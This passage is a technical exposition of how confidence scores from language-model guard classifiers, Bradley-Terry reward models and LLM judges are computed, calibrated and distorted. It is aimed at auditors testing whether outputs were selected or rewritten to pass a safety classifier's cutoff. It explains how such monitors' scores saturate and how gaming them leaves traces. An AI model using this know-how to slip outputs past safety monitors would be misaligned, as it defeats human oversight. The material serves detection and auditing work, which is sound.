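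The alternative is to convert both probabilities to logits before subtracting, but that changes the order of the images. An image with probabilities of 0.999 for the human and 0.99 for the classifier has a difference of 0.009, while one with 0.60 and 0.55 has a difference of 0.05. In logits the differences are 2.3 and 0.2, so the first image has the higher reject score. A cutoff at the same percentile would defer different images. If the density test stopped rejecting after the conversion, this would suggest that saturation had caused the earlier rejections, but the new test would no longer concern the cutoff that the system used.

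## Confidence scores of language-model safety classifiers

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Its score usually begins as the difference between two raw outputs (a logit), which anyone who runs the model can save before converting it to a probability. Some other ways of computing guard scores put breaks in the distribution that using logits can't remove.

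### From the first word to a score

Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, writes its verdict as text. The first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and a code for the type of harm, such as S2, follows "unsafe". Before writing each token (a word or part of one), the model computes a raw output for every token in its vocabulary. The score uses only the first position. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep the raw output a for "unsafe" and b for "safe", ignore the rest, and renormalise:

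P(unsafe) = e^a/(e^a + e^b)

This is the two-label softmax, so its logit is a − b. A service then blocks the text if P(unsafe) reaches the cutoff.

A softmax over the whole vocabulary gives a lower score for "unsafe" than a softmax over only "safe" and "unsafe", because other tokens take some of the probability. A reply in ctdfuji's Hugging Face thread, *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, includes code that computes the full-vocabulary score and prints 0.9747 for "unsafe". The remaining 0.0253 is shared by "safe" and every other token. The two-token score would also be 0.9747 if "safe" had all of that remainder, but it would be 0.987 if "safe" had half. In the second case, a service with a cutoff of 0.98 would block the text using the two-token score and allow it using the full-vocabulary score. Neither method creates a jump by itself, but an analyst has to know which one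 produced the logged scores.

The last piece of code in the same thread looks up "unsafe" as token 39527, but an earlier printout lists it as token 39257. Anyone who copied the code would record the probability of an unrelated token, which is probably close to 0 for almost every text.

Scores computed from a truncated list of token probabilities can contain a real break. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, estimate the probability of each harm category by summing the probabilities of the possible verdicts that contain its code. To limit computation, they keep only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a total probability of, for example, 0.99. This method ranks texts better than using the probabilities of the codes that the model writes. For Llama Guard 3 on synthetic test data, it raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.777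 to 0.906 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking).

Suppose an analyst reconstructs P(unsafe) from such a list, under the usual rule that the list ends once its total probability reaches 0.99. If "safe" has a probability of 0.995, "unsafe" never enters the list and its score is exactly 0. If "safe" has 0.985 and "unsafe" has the rest, both enter and the score is 0.015. No score can fall between 0 and about 0.01, so the density jumps at 0.01 and has a mass point at 0, even without any selection. In logits, the jump is at −4.6 and the mass point is at minus infinity. Category scores multiply P(unsafe) by the probability of a particular code, which blurs the jump but keeps the mass point.

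### Calibration error

A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Liu and colleagues measured how far nine guard models fall short of this on twelve datasets. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

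For example, if 70% of predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 80%, that bin adds 0.7 × 18, or 12.6 percentage points. The table gives the results on eleven of the datasets. Three of the models classify only responses.

| Guard model | Prompts: average ECE (%) | Prompts: range over seven datasets | Responses: average ECE (%) | Responses: range over four datasets |
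|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 9.0–68.1 | 22.7 | 14.2–29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 12.2–34.7 | 23.2 | 12.8–29.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 7.6–33.4 | 24.0 | 11.1–32.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 22.7 | 8.0–50.5 | 26.1 | 18.1–30.9 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 22.0 | 8.2–59.4 | 19.4 | 15.2–25.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 4.4–33.8 | 18.8 | 12.8–23.3 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0 | 15.1–52.5 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8 | 13.1–25.6 |
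| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 | 7.7–17.7 |

The twelfth dataset contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. WildGuard labeled these prompts well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the confidence of four models on 1,725 prompts from the WildGuardMix test set. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Aegis-Guard-P was less extreme, but it also had more predictions above 90% than at lower levels. The main text includes Aegis-Guard-P in a general trend toward overconfidence, while the appendix lists both Aegis models and MD-Judge as not overconfident.

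These plots show confidence in the predicted class, which *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun et al., 2026) distinguishes from the class probability. A P(unsafe) of 0.1 and one of 0.9 both appear as 0.9, so the plots can't show how many scores lie near a cutoff on P(unsafe).

Even so, the plots give a rough idea of the saturation. A confidence above 90% means a logit above 2.2 or below −2.2. If the logits were normally distributed around 0, their standard deviation would have to exceed about 3.3 for more than half of them to lie that far out. The earlier simulation used 3. With 1,725 scores and a standard deviation of 3.3, about 64 scores would fall between 0.98 and 0.99 and about 141 between 0.99 and 1, a difference of 5 standard errors even without any selection. Real guard scores probably form two clusters rather than one normal curve, so this calculation only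 indicates the likely size of the problem.

### Overconfidence without crowding, and crowding without overconfidence

A classifier is overconfident when its scores overstate how often it is right, which can happen without any crowding of scores near 1. For example, a classifier that always reports 0.7 and is right half the time is overconfident, but none of its scores is near 1. Scores can also crowd near 1 without overconfidence. If each text in the earlier simulation were unsafe with exactly the probability that the classifier gave it, the classifier would be perfectly calibrated, but the false excess of 9 standard errors at 0.99 would remain.

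ECE also gives little information about scores near 0.99. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins, so the last one runs from 0.933 to 1 and contains every logit above 2.6. Moving a thousand scores from 0.95 to 0.9999 would change the bin's average confidence by at most about 5 percentage points, but could completely change a histogram near a cutoff of 0.99.

Guard models with similar ECEs can differ greatly in cross-entropy loss. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on seven datasets. Llama Guard 4 and Google's ShieldGemma 9B had similar average ECEs, 12.7% and 11.9%. Their Brier scores, the mean squared difference between the probability and the 0-or-1 label, were also close, at 0.127 and 0.119. But Llama Guard 4's average cross-entropy loss was 1.69, about four times ShieldGemma's 0.40.

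The difference probably comes from the size of the errors' logits. A nearly certain error adds about 1 to the total Brier score whether its logit is 7 or 17, but it adds about 7 or 17 to the total cross-entropy loss. If nearly certain errors account for most of Llama Guard 4's Brier score and cross-entropy loss, they make up about 13% of its predictions and have an average loss of about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.999998 for the wrong label.

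Lek and colleagues also showed each guard model prompts from left to right, adding a tenth of the text at a time. The scores of existing guard models often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase appeared. If small edits often change scores this sharply, rewriting texts to pass a cutoff may move their scores far beyond it. The evidence of rewriting would then be a shortage of scores just on the failing side, without a cluster just on the passing side.

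LLaDA-Guard computes its logit by hiding parts of the text and measuring how much better it can reconstruct them assuming the text is unsafe than assuming it is safe. The difference in log-likelihood is the logit, which a sigmoid turns into P(unsafe). The calculation averages over three random choices of what to hide, so scoring the same text again can give a slightly different result. An auditor looking for selection should use the scores that the service acted on, because new scores would blur a jump at the cutoff.

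Calibration also varies with the kind of text being classified. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on records of AI agents' actions and on safety policies supplied with the input, formats that most of the models had not been trained on. Every public guard model had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30 percentage points on at least one of three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard's ECE on responses to jailbreaks ranged from 10.5% for answers by Llama 2 to 49.4% for answers by Solar, although these groups contained only 69 and 45 answers. To separate selection from saturation, an analyst could compare the suspect scores with a baseline sample of scores from comparable outputs that nobody optimised against the cutoff. These results suggest that the baseline outputs should come from the same language model and use the same input format as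 the suspect ones.

### Training on estimated probabilities

Most guard models learn from binary safe/unsafe labels, and the loss on such a label keeps falling as the logit grows. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) instead trains a guard model on estimated probabilities. The model reads the first few steps of an answer and predicts the chance that the finished answer will be unsafe. For each training target, the language model completes the answer 16 times and a second model judges each completion. If 12 of the 16 are judged unsafe, the target is 0.75.

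For a target t and a prediction q, the loss is −t ln q − (1−t) ln(1−q), which is lowest at q = t. A target of 15/16 therefore moves the logit toward 2.7 rather than infinity, so there should be less crowding than with yes-or-no labels. Some crowding will remain because all 16 completions often agree. When the true risk is 1%, the target is exactly 0 about 85% of the time, and a target of 0 pushes the logit down without limit. But similar answers sometimes have a target of 1/16, so the best prediction for the group stays above 0.

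ProbGuard takes as input the 50 highest token probabilities at each step, rescaled to sum to 1. This truncation doesn't create the break described earlier, because it applies to the guard model's input and not to the score it returns.

Huang and colleagues report that ProbGuard cut the average Brier score by 79.6% and the average ECE by 71.9% compared with the best alternative. They calculated both against the 16-completion estimates, not human labels. Models such as Llama Guard 3 were trained to classify existing text, so a poor result on this forecasting task doesn't show that their scores are more crowded. The paper contains no histogram of ProbGuard's scores that would show how much crowding remains.

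### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Developers can also recalibrate a finished guard model by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T. They choose T to minimise the loss on a validation set. A T above 1 moves probabilities away from 0 and 1. If the original logits have density g(z), the new ones have density T·g(Tz), so the limits on either side of a jump in the density are both multiplied by T and their ratio stays the same.

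Temperature scaling does move the jump, however. If outputs were selected at an original score of 0.99, a logit of 4.6, and the developer then applied T = 2, the jump is now at a logit of 2.3, or a probability of 0.909. An auditor who kept testing at 0.99 would be examining texts with an original logit of 9.2, which was not the selection cutoff. In general, a cutoff on the new scale corresponds to T times its logit on the old one. Only a cutoff of 0.5 stays in place, because its logit is 0.

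Dividing the logits by 2 also changes how scores crowd near the cutoff. In the simulated example, the bins of width 0.01 just below and just above 0.99 held 345 and 628 scores. After the division, the same bins hold about 36 and 11. The upper bin goes from an excess of 9 standard errors to a shortfall of 3.7, with no tampering in either case. The division moves the original cutoff to 0.909, where the bins on either side hold about 100 and 98.

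Contextual calibration shifts the logits instead of shrinking them. It measures the probability the guard model gives each label on an input with no content, such as a single space, and divides the label's probability on the real input by that value. After renormalising, this is equivalent to subtracting the empty input's logit from every logit. A jump in the scores again keeps its ratio but changes position. A cutoff of 0.5 also corresponds to a different original score, so some labels change.

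Liu and colleagues chose each model's temperature using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied that temperature to all the datasets. The table shows the change in average ECE, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Guard model | Prompts: temperature scaling | Prompts: contextual calibration | Responses: temperature scaling | Responses: contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | −2.2 | −2.7 | −3.3 | −3.6 |
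| Llama Guard 2 | −0.7 | −2.9 | −2.7 | +7.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −2.0 | +6.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | +0.1 | −1.0 | −1.9 | −7.1 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| WildGuard | −0.4 | +9.7 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | −1.8 | +10.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | −3.2 | +8.7 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | +3.1 | +21.9 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE on responses for every model except MD-Judge, but never by more than 3.3 points. It worked better when the validation set resembled the test data. Tuning the temperature on only 100 examples from WildGuardMix reduced Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset's prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the temperature tuned on XSTest reduced it to 26.0%.

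The gains are modest partly because temperature scaling can't correct a bias toward one label. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the unsafe WildGuardMix prompts but wrongly flagged only 4.4% of the safe ones. Contextual calibration can correct this bias. Llama Guard 3 gives a single space a 9.5% probability of being unsafe, so a cutoff of 0.5 after calibration corresponds to an original P(unsafe) of 0.095. That is close to the cutoffs of around 0.1 at which the F1 scores of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B peaked on *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures.

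Contextual calibration can also overcorrect severely. WildGuard gives an input containing only a space a 0.5% probability of being unsafe, so after calibration it labels a prompt unsafe whenever its original score is above 0.5%. Its ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on two datasets that contain only unsafe prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe.

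### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Two other common methods replace scores with a limited set of values. Histogram binning divides the original scores into intervals and replaces each score with the share of validation examples in its interval that were unsafe. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function to the validation labels, and the data determine where each step begins and ends. Both methods create mass points, because all the scores in an interval or on a step become a single value.

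With ten equal-width bins, about 2,320 of the 10,000 simulated scores lie above 0.9 and would all receive the same new score, perhaps 0.97. A density test at a nearby cutoff would then have no density to estimate. Taking logits would change these scores to about 3.5, but they would still be identical, and any new score of exactly 1 would have an infinite logit. Isotonic regression can easily produce scores of exactly 1 because the highest-scoring validation examples are often all unsafe.

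These methods can also hide a real jump. If someone had selected outputs at an original score of 0.99, the scores on both sides of that cutoff would fall in the same bin and become equal. Nobody can recover the jump from the new scores, but the original probabilities or logits would still show it.

### Capped logits

Some models also limit the range of their raw outputs. Gemma 2, the Google model family that ShieldGemma is built on, replaces each raw output x with 30·tanh(x/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. A model fine-tuned from Gemma 2 keeps this step unless its developers remove it, so ShieldGemma's outputs are probably capped too. Its configuration file would show whether they are.

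The cap is smooth and barely changes small outputs, but it compresses large ones. Raw outputs of 25 and 20 become 20.5 and 17.5, so their difference shrinks from 5 to 3.0 and the two-token score drops from 0.993 to 0.952. Raw outputs of 3 and 0 hardly change and also give 0.952.

The logit to test for a jump is the difference between the capped outputs, because the service's decision depends on them. Undoing the cap first would scatter texts that were next to each other at the cutoff and blur any jump there. The two texts in this example, for instance, have practically the same score but uncapped differences of 5 and 3.

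A guard model can also have a bounded logit by design. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, which checks a chatbot's answers as they are written. It compares a numerical summary of its input with two small sets of reference vectors learned in training, one safe and one harmful. Each similarity lies between −1 and 1. ResponseGuard divides the similarities by 0.2 and subtracts one from the other, which gives a logit between −10 and 10 and a probability between 0.00005 and 0.99995. A cutoff of 0.99 is less than halfway to the upper bound in logits, so the bound should not affect a test there. However, dividing these logits by 2 would lower the highest possible probability to 0.993, so no score could exceed a cutoff of 0.995.

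## Preference probabilities from Bradley-Terry reward models

Most reward models learn from comparisons, whereas a guard model classifies one text at a time. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and training raises the reward of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual formula for converting the two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other.

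### The margin is a logit

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts by assuming that each response has a positive strength. A judge prefers the first response with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, gives

P(first preferred) = e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁−r₂))).

The Bradley-Terry model is again a two-output softmax, here applied to the rewards r₁ and r₂. The probability p that the first response is preferred is the sigmoid of the margin, r₁ − r₂, so the margin is the logit of p. Margins of 1, 3 and 5 give probabilities of about 0.73, 0.95 and 0.993. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the margin and turns p into 1 − p.

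*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the sigmoid by assuming that each annotator misjudges both responses somewhat and that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. If the difference instead follows a standard normal distribution, a margin of 3 gives a probability of 0.9987, whose log-odds are 6.6. Taking log-odds therefore recovers the margin only if the model used a sigmoid to compute the probability.

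### A single reward has no fixed zero

The training loss depends only on the margin between the two rewards, so adding the same number to both does not change the loss. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this number can differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose two responses have rewards of 6 and 3. Their margin is 3, and the sigmoids of the rewards are 0.998 and 0.953. Another model with the same preferences might give every response to this prompt a reward 5 lower. The margin would still be 3, but the sigmoids would be 0.73 and 0.12. A cutoff of 0.9 on each reward's sigmoid would pass both responses under the first model and neither under the second.

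The offset also affects how many scores crowd near 0 or 1. When logits are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, as in the earlier simulation, 6% of scores are above 0.99. Adding 5 to every logit raises that share to 55%. A tall bar above 0.99 in a histogram of squashed single rewards may therefore come from the offset alone.

Some training methods restrict the offset. *BaseReward* (2025) describes a penalty on the squared sum of a pair's two rewards, which pulls their midpoint toward zero, but its default training omits it. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) penalise the square of the average reward in each training batch. This keeps the overall average near zero, but individual prompts can still have large offsets if the high and low ones cancel out.

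Hong and colleagues also tested a loss that pushes the chosen response's reward above zero and the rejected response's below zero. This gives zero a meaning, but the models were consistently less accurate than ordinary Bradley-Terry models. Reward models trained on good-or-bad labels instead of pairs also have a meaningful zero, because their reward is the logit of the probability that the response is good.

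### Where developers place cutoffs

A developer assembling training data might keep only the pairs that a reward model ranks with a probability of at least 0.9. This is the same as requiring a margin of at least about 2.2 between the two reward scores, so any offset shared by both scores cancels. The filter removes every pair with a smaller margin, so an analyst looking for earlier selection needs the scores from before the filter.

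Other cutoffs compare a response with a reference. Wang and colleagues trained a language model further and then used a separate reward model to count its wins. A response won on helpfulness if its reward exceeded the 85th percentile of rewards for the earlier model's responses, and on harmlessness if it exceeded the 95th. When they trained for both properties, a response had to exceed the median on each.

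For helpfulness training, they also used the 85th percentile as the reference reward for each prompt. They scored 64 responses per prompt and assumed the rewards followed a normal distribution, so a percentile was the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They then trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation from the prompt.

An 85th percentile calculated this way from 64 rewards has a standard error of about 0.15 standard deviations, before counting any prediction error. Recalculating the references would shift each prompt's cutoff slightly and blur a jump at the cutoff, so a test for selection needs the developer's own references.

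### How far margins spread

The log-sigmoid loss keeps falling as margins grow. A reward model typically scores a response by multiplying the language model's last internal vector for it by a fixed set of weights, so the margin is those weights times the difference between the two responses' vectors. Hong and colleagues found that the overall size of the weights stayed near 1 during training, while the differences between the vectors grew longer and more variable, with a lengthening tail of very large ones. Longer differences allow larger margins but do not guarantee them, because the margin also depends on the angle between the difference and the weights.

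The paper's penalty on the average reward in a batch made the vectors' lengths less variable. The published formula pushes every reward in a batch by the same amount, so it doesn't act directly on margins. The gradient printed in the paper doesn't match this formula, because it is proportional to each response's own reward, as it would be for a penalty on the squared rewards.

Published accuracy and loss figures can give a rough idea of the margins. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. If each margin is the better response's score minus the other's, accuracy is the share of positive margins, and the loss is the log-sigmoid loss described earlier.

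If the margins in a category are normally distributed, the mean and standard deviation of that distribution must reproduce both figures. The last three columns below are original calculations based on that assumption.

| Category | Accuracy | Average loss | Standard deviation of margins | Share above 0.9 | Share above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, narrow fit | 95.0% | 0.180 | 1.5 | 57% | 8% |
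| Chat, wide fit | 95.0% | 0.180 | 7.4 | 91% | 85% |
| Chat Hard, only fit | 48.8% | 1.040 | 1.8 | 11% | 0.5% |
| Safety, narrow fit | 75.3% | 0.519 | 0.9 | 4% | Below 0.1% |
| Safety, wide fit | 75.3% | 0.519 | 1.9 | 33% | 5% |
| Reasoning, narrow fit | 93.8% | 0.383 | 0.6 | 1% | Below 0.1% |
| Reasoning, wide fit | 93.8% | 0.383 | 13.6 | 92% | 88% |

Three categories have two solutions because the same loss can come from small margins, which give a small loss on nearly every pair, or from huge margins, which give almost no loss on most pairs and a large loss on the few the model ranks wrongly. The narrow fits for Chat and Reasoning seem more plausible, because the wide ones need margins several times as spread out as the same model's margins on Chat Hard. But margins may not be normally distributed in a category that mixes easy and difficult pairs.

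Among 10,000 Chat pairs, the narrow fit puts about 920 between 0.98 and 0.99 and about 770 above the 0.99 cutoff. The wide fit puts about 210 and 8,470 in the same bins. Nobody selected pairs in either case. Accuracy and average loss cannot distinguish the two fits, so an auditor needs the margins themselves.

Reward models give another reason to take the baseline sample from the same language model as the suspect responses. Hong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model's internal vectors varied in length between familiar and unfamiliar prompts and responses. In one comparison on new prompts, switching to responses from unfamiliar language models reduced the rank correlation with a stronger reward model from 0.705 to 0.587.

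### Which response comes first

The shape of a margin histogram depends on which reward the analyst subtracts from which. If the order is random, the margins are symmetric around zero. Subtracting the rejected response's reward from that of the annotator's chosen response shifts the margins toward positive values.

For a well-calibrated reward model, this reordering multiplies the density at probability p by 2p. The density at 0.9 is then nine times the density at 0.1, because the model is right nine times out of ten at that confidence. If the density was flat around 0.5 under random ordering, the bin from 0.5 to 0.55 now holds about 10% more pairs than the bin from 0.45 to 0.5. Around a cutoff of 0.99, 2p hardly changes, so the reordering adds almost nothing to the density's slope.

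The lean remains when scores are expressed in logits, but it never creates a jump in the density. It adds 1 − p to the density's relative slope. This added amount is 0.5 per unit of margin at a margin of 0 and only 0.01 at a margin of 4.6.

Putting the higher reward first does create one, at a probability of 0.5 and a margin of 0, because it folds the scores as described earlier. Restoring the original order removes it.

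Some analysts include every pair in both orders to avoid choosing one. Each pair then contributes both p and 1 − p, so the counts on either side of 0.5 are equal by construction. A test at 0.5 could not detect selection in such data, and there would appear to be twice as many pairs as there really are.

### Pooling prompts

Margins can be much more spread out on some prompts than on others. Suppose half of 10,000 pairs come from prompts whose margins are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, perhaps because the answers are nearly identical. The other half have a standard deviation of 5. The combined density has a narrow peak on a broad base, with a bend where the two meet.

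A cutoff at a probability of 0.75, or a margin of 1.1, lies on that bend. About 700 pairs fall within half a unit of margin below the cutoff and about 260 within half a unit above it, a difference of 14 standard errors even without selection. The sigmoid's squashing doesn't cause this difference, because the bins are in logits. With bins 0.1 wide, the counts are about 83 and 67, a difference that could be due to chance.

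Dividing each margin by its prompt's standard deviation would make the distributions more alike, but it would also turn a single cutoff on the margin into a different cutoff for each prompt. Testing groups of similar prompts separately keeps the same cutoff for every prompt.

Pooling raw rewards across prompts is riskier than pooling reward differences because each prompt has its own offset. If a dataset keeps only the responses that beat their prompt's reference, the histogram would jump at a different raw reward for each prompt, and pooling could average these jumps away. Subtracting the reference's reward from each response's reward puts every jump at zero.

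Wang and colleagues made prompts comparable in their histograms by subtracting the median reward of the earlier model's responses. Subtracting the median of the plotted responses themselves would be a mistake because it would put equal numbers of responses on either side of zero for every prompt, regardless of their rewards.

### Log-sigmoid rewards

Wang and colleagues also proposed passing the difference from the reference through a log-sigmoid before training:

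u = ln σ(r − r_ref),

where σ is the sigmoid. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference, so u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

The log-sigmoid transformation gives diminishing returns above the reference. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, and the penalty for departing from the earlier model has a weight of 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by 10. Training on the log-sigmoid rewards multiplies it by 1.01.

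In their experiments, applying the log-sigmoid to the raw reward without a reference gave worse results than using the raw reward alone. Omitting the reference amounts to using zero as the reference for every prompt, and the reward's zero point is arbitrary.

The log-sigmoid, u, saturates only for large positive differences. It maps differences of −5, 0, 3 and 5 from the reference to −5.007, −0.693, −0.049 and −0.007. If g is the density of the differences and p the corresponding probability, the density of u is g/(1 − p). This is about 100 times g near p = 0.99 and almost equal to g near p = 0.01. If g has a jump, the ratio of the densities on either side of it stays the same, as with a sigmoid.

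Unlike the sigmoid, the log-sigmoid adds a slope to the distribution of scores even at p = 0.5, where many developers would put the cutoff for beating the reference. Suppose the reward differences r − r_ref are evenly spread around zero, where the log-sigmoid score u = ln p is −0.693. The bin from u = −0.893 to −0.693 covers 0.37 units of reward difference, and the bin from −0.693 to −0.493 covers 0.45, so the upper bin holds 23% more scores. Converting the scores back to reward differences with r − r_ref = −ln(e^(−u) − 1) removes the excess.

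This conversion is impossible when a developer has logged only the sum of two transformed rewards, as for a model trained to be both helpful and harmless, because many combinations of the two rewards give the same sum. A jump at the helpfulness cutoff would be spread across a range of sums, and no change of scale could restore it.

Training against a reward can push many responses past the reference without creating a jump there. In the ideal case that Wang and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the earlier model's probability of each response by e^(u/γ), up to a constant for each prompt. Here u is the quantity that training maximises, and γ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. When u is the raw reward or its log-sigmoid, this factor changes smoothly with the reward.

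Turning the reward into a pass or fail instead creates a jump in the density at the cutoff. If u is 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it, training multiplies the density just above the cutoff by e^(1/γ) relative to the density just below it. With γ = 1, a density that was smooth before training jumps by a factor of about 2.7, in both margins and preference probabilities.

Real training only approximates this ideal. The jump would also be hard to see if a different reward model scored the responses, because some responses would pass under one model but not the other. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained against one reward model and counted wins with a larger one.

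### Rewards with a distribution

Some newer reward models estimate a range of possible rewards for each response. Sun, Cheng and colleagues propose PURM, which models each response's reward as a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. The preference probability is the sigmoid of the reward margin between two responses, averaged over the distribution of possible margins.

Uncertainty therefore moves the probability toward 0.5. Two responses whose mean rewards differ by 5 have a preference probability of 0.993 if both rewards are certain. If each reward has a standard deviation of 3, the probability is about 0.86, and its logit is 1.8 rather than 5. The logit of the final probability depends on both the uncertainty and the difference between the mean rewards, so an analyst who wants that difference has to save the means. PURM's training estimates the average by random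 sampling, so a probability calculated that way can vary slightly between runs.

During the language model's training, PURM subtracts a penalty from a response's reward based on how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of up to 10,000 previous samples. The same response can therefore receive different penalised rewards at different times, so a test should use the logged values, as with LLaDA-Guard.

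*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry scores make it hard to set a trusted cutoff for acceptable quality, because they express only relative preferences. Its model, OPRM, gives each response a probability for every whole-number rating from 1 to 9. The reported reward is usually the probability-weighted average of these ratings, so it can fall between whole numbers.

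OPRM's preference probability is the chance that the first response gets a strictly higher rating than the second, so ties count for neither response. If two responses are each equally likely to get any of the nine ratings, they tie one time in nine, and each has a preference probability of 0.44. The logit of this probability is negative in both orders, whereas swapping the responses in a Bradley-Terry model changes the logit's sign. Because of ties, even the higher of the two probabilities can be below 0.5.

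An additional training step uses quality labels to concentrate the scores of good responses between 7 and 9, normal ones between 4 and 6, and bad ones between 1 and 3. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad responses that experts selected, this step pushed the scores toward the top and bottom ranges.

A service that used 7 as its pass mark would therefore probably get few scores just below the cutoff and many above it, even if nobody had selected responses. The training labels would cause this pattern, and rescaling the average rating to 0–1 and taking its logit would not remove it. A baseline sample would show how much of the pattern comes from the model.

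## Scores from language-model judges and reward-hacking detectors

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that a developer prompts to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Developers also prompt such models to detect particular faults in another model's work. Some judges' scores are probabilities of verdict tokens, computed from the model's logits, while others are numbers that the model writes out as text.

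### Verdict tokens and written numbers

A judge that must answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" has a logit, just as a guard model does. A judge that gives a rating from 1 to 5 computes a raw output for each digit, and a softmax over the five digits gives each rating a probability. The rating itself has no logit, but the chance of passing a cutoff does. If ratings of 4 and 5 pass, this logit is

ln(P(4) + P(5)) − ln(P(1) + P(2) + P(3)).

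Other judges write a number such as 85 out of 100, choosing it token by token. An analyst can compute ln(0.85/0.15), which is about 1.7, but no step in the model produced that value. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a score of 3.8, which a model writes as "3", "." and "8". The probability of "3" covers every score that starts with 3, including 3.1 and 3.9, so it doesn't measure the model's confidence in 3.8.

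### Reasoning before the verdict

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares two ways of turning a judge's probabilities into a verdict. One takes the mode, the most probable rating, which is normally the one the judge writes. The other takes the mean of the ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

GPT-4o and three smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B) judged 2,985 response pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench, another benchmark with human preferences. The judges scored the two responses from 1 to 9 in separate prompts, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one. The mean agreed with the human preference more often than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, task, prompt and data.

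Each judge did every task with and without a short written explanation before the verdict. The table shows the average standard deviation of the judge's probabilities over the possible verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Task | RewardBench: with explanation | RewardBench: without | MT-Bench: with explanation | MT-Bench: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Score separately | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
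| GPT-4o | Score together | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o | Name the better | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Score separately | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Score together | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Name the better | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

The explanation narrowed the distribution in all twelve comparisons. When GPT-4o named the better response on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell to 0.002. A toss-up between two verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.5, so at most 0.4% of the response pairs can have been toss-ups. Without the explanation, the limit is 13%.

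This happens because the judge computes the verdict's probability after reading its explanation. Suppose that 70% of the explanations a judge might write conclude that a text is unsafe, and that the verdict agrees with the explanation with a probability of 0.999. Averaged over all possible explanations, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.70, a logit of 0.8. But the judge writes only one explanation, so the logged score is either 0.999 or 0.001, a logit of 6.9 or −6.9. That score mostly measures how closely the verdict follows the explanation and leaves out the uncertainty about which explanation the judge would write.

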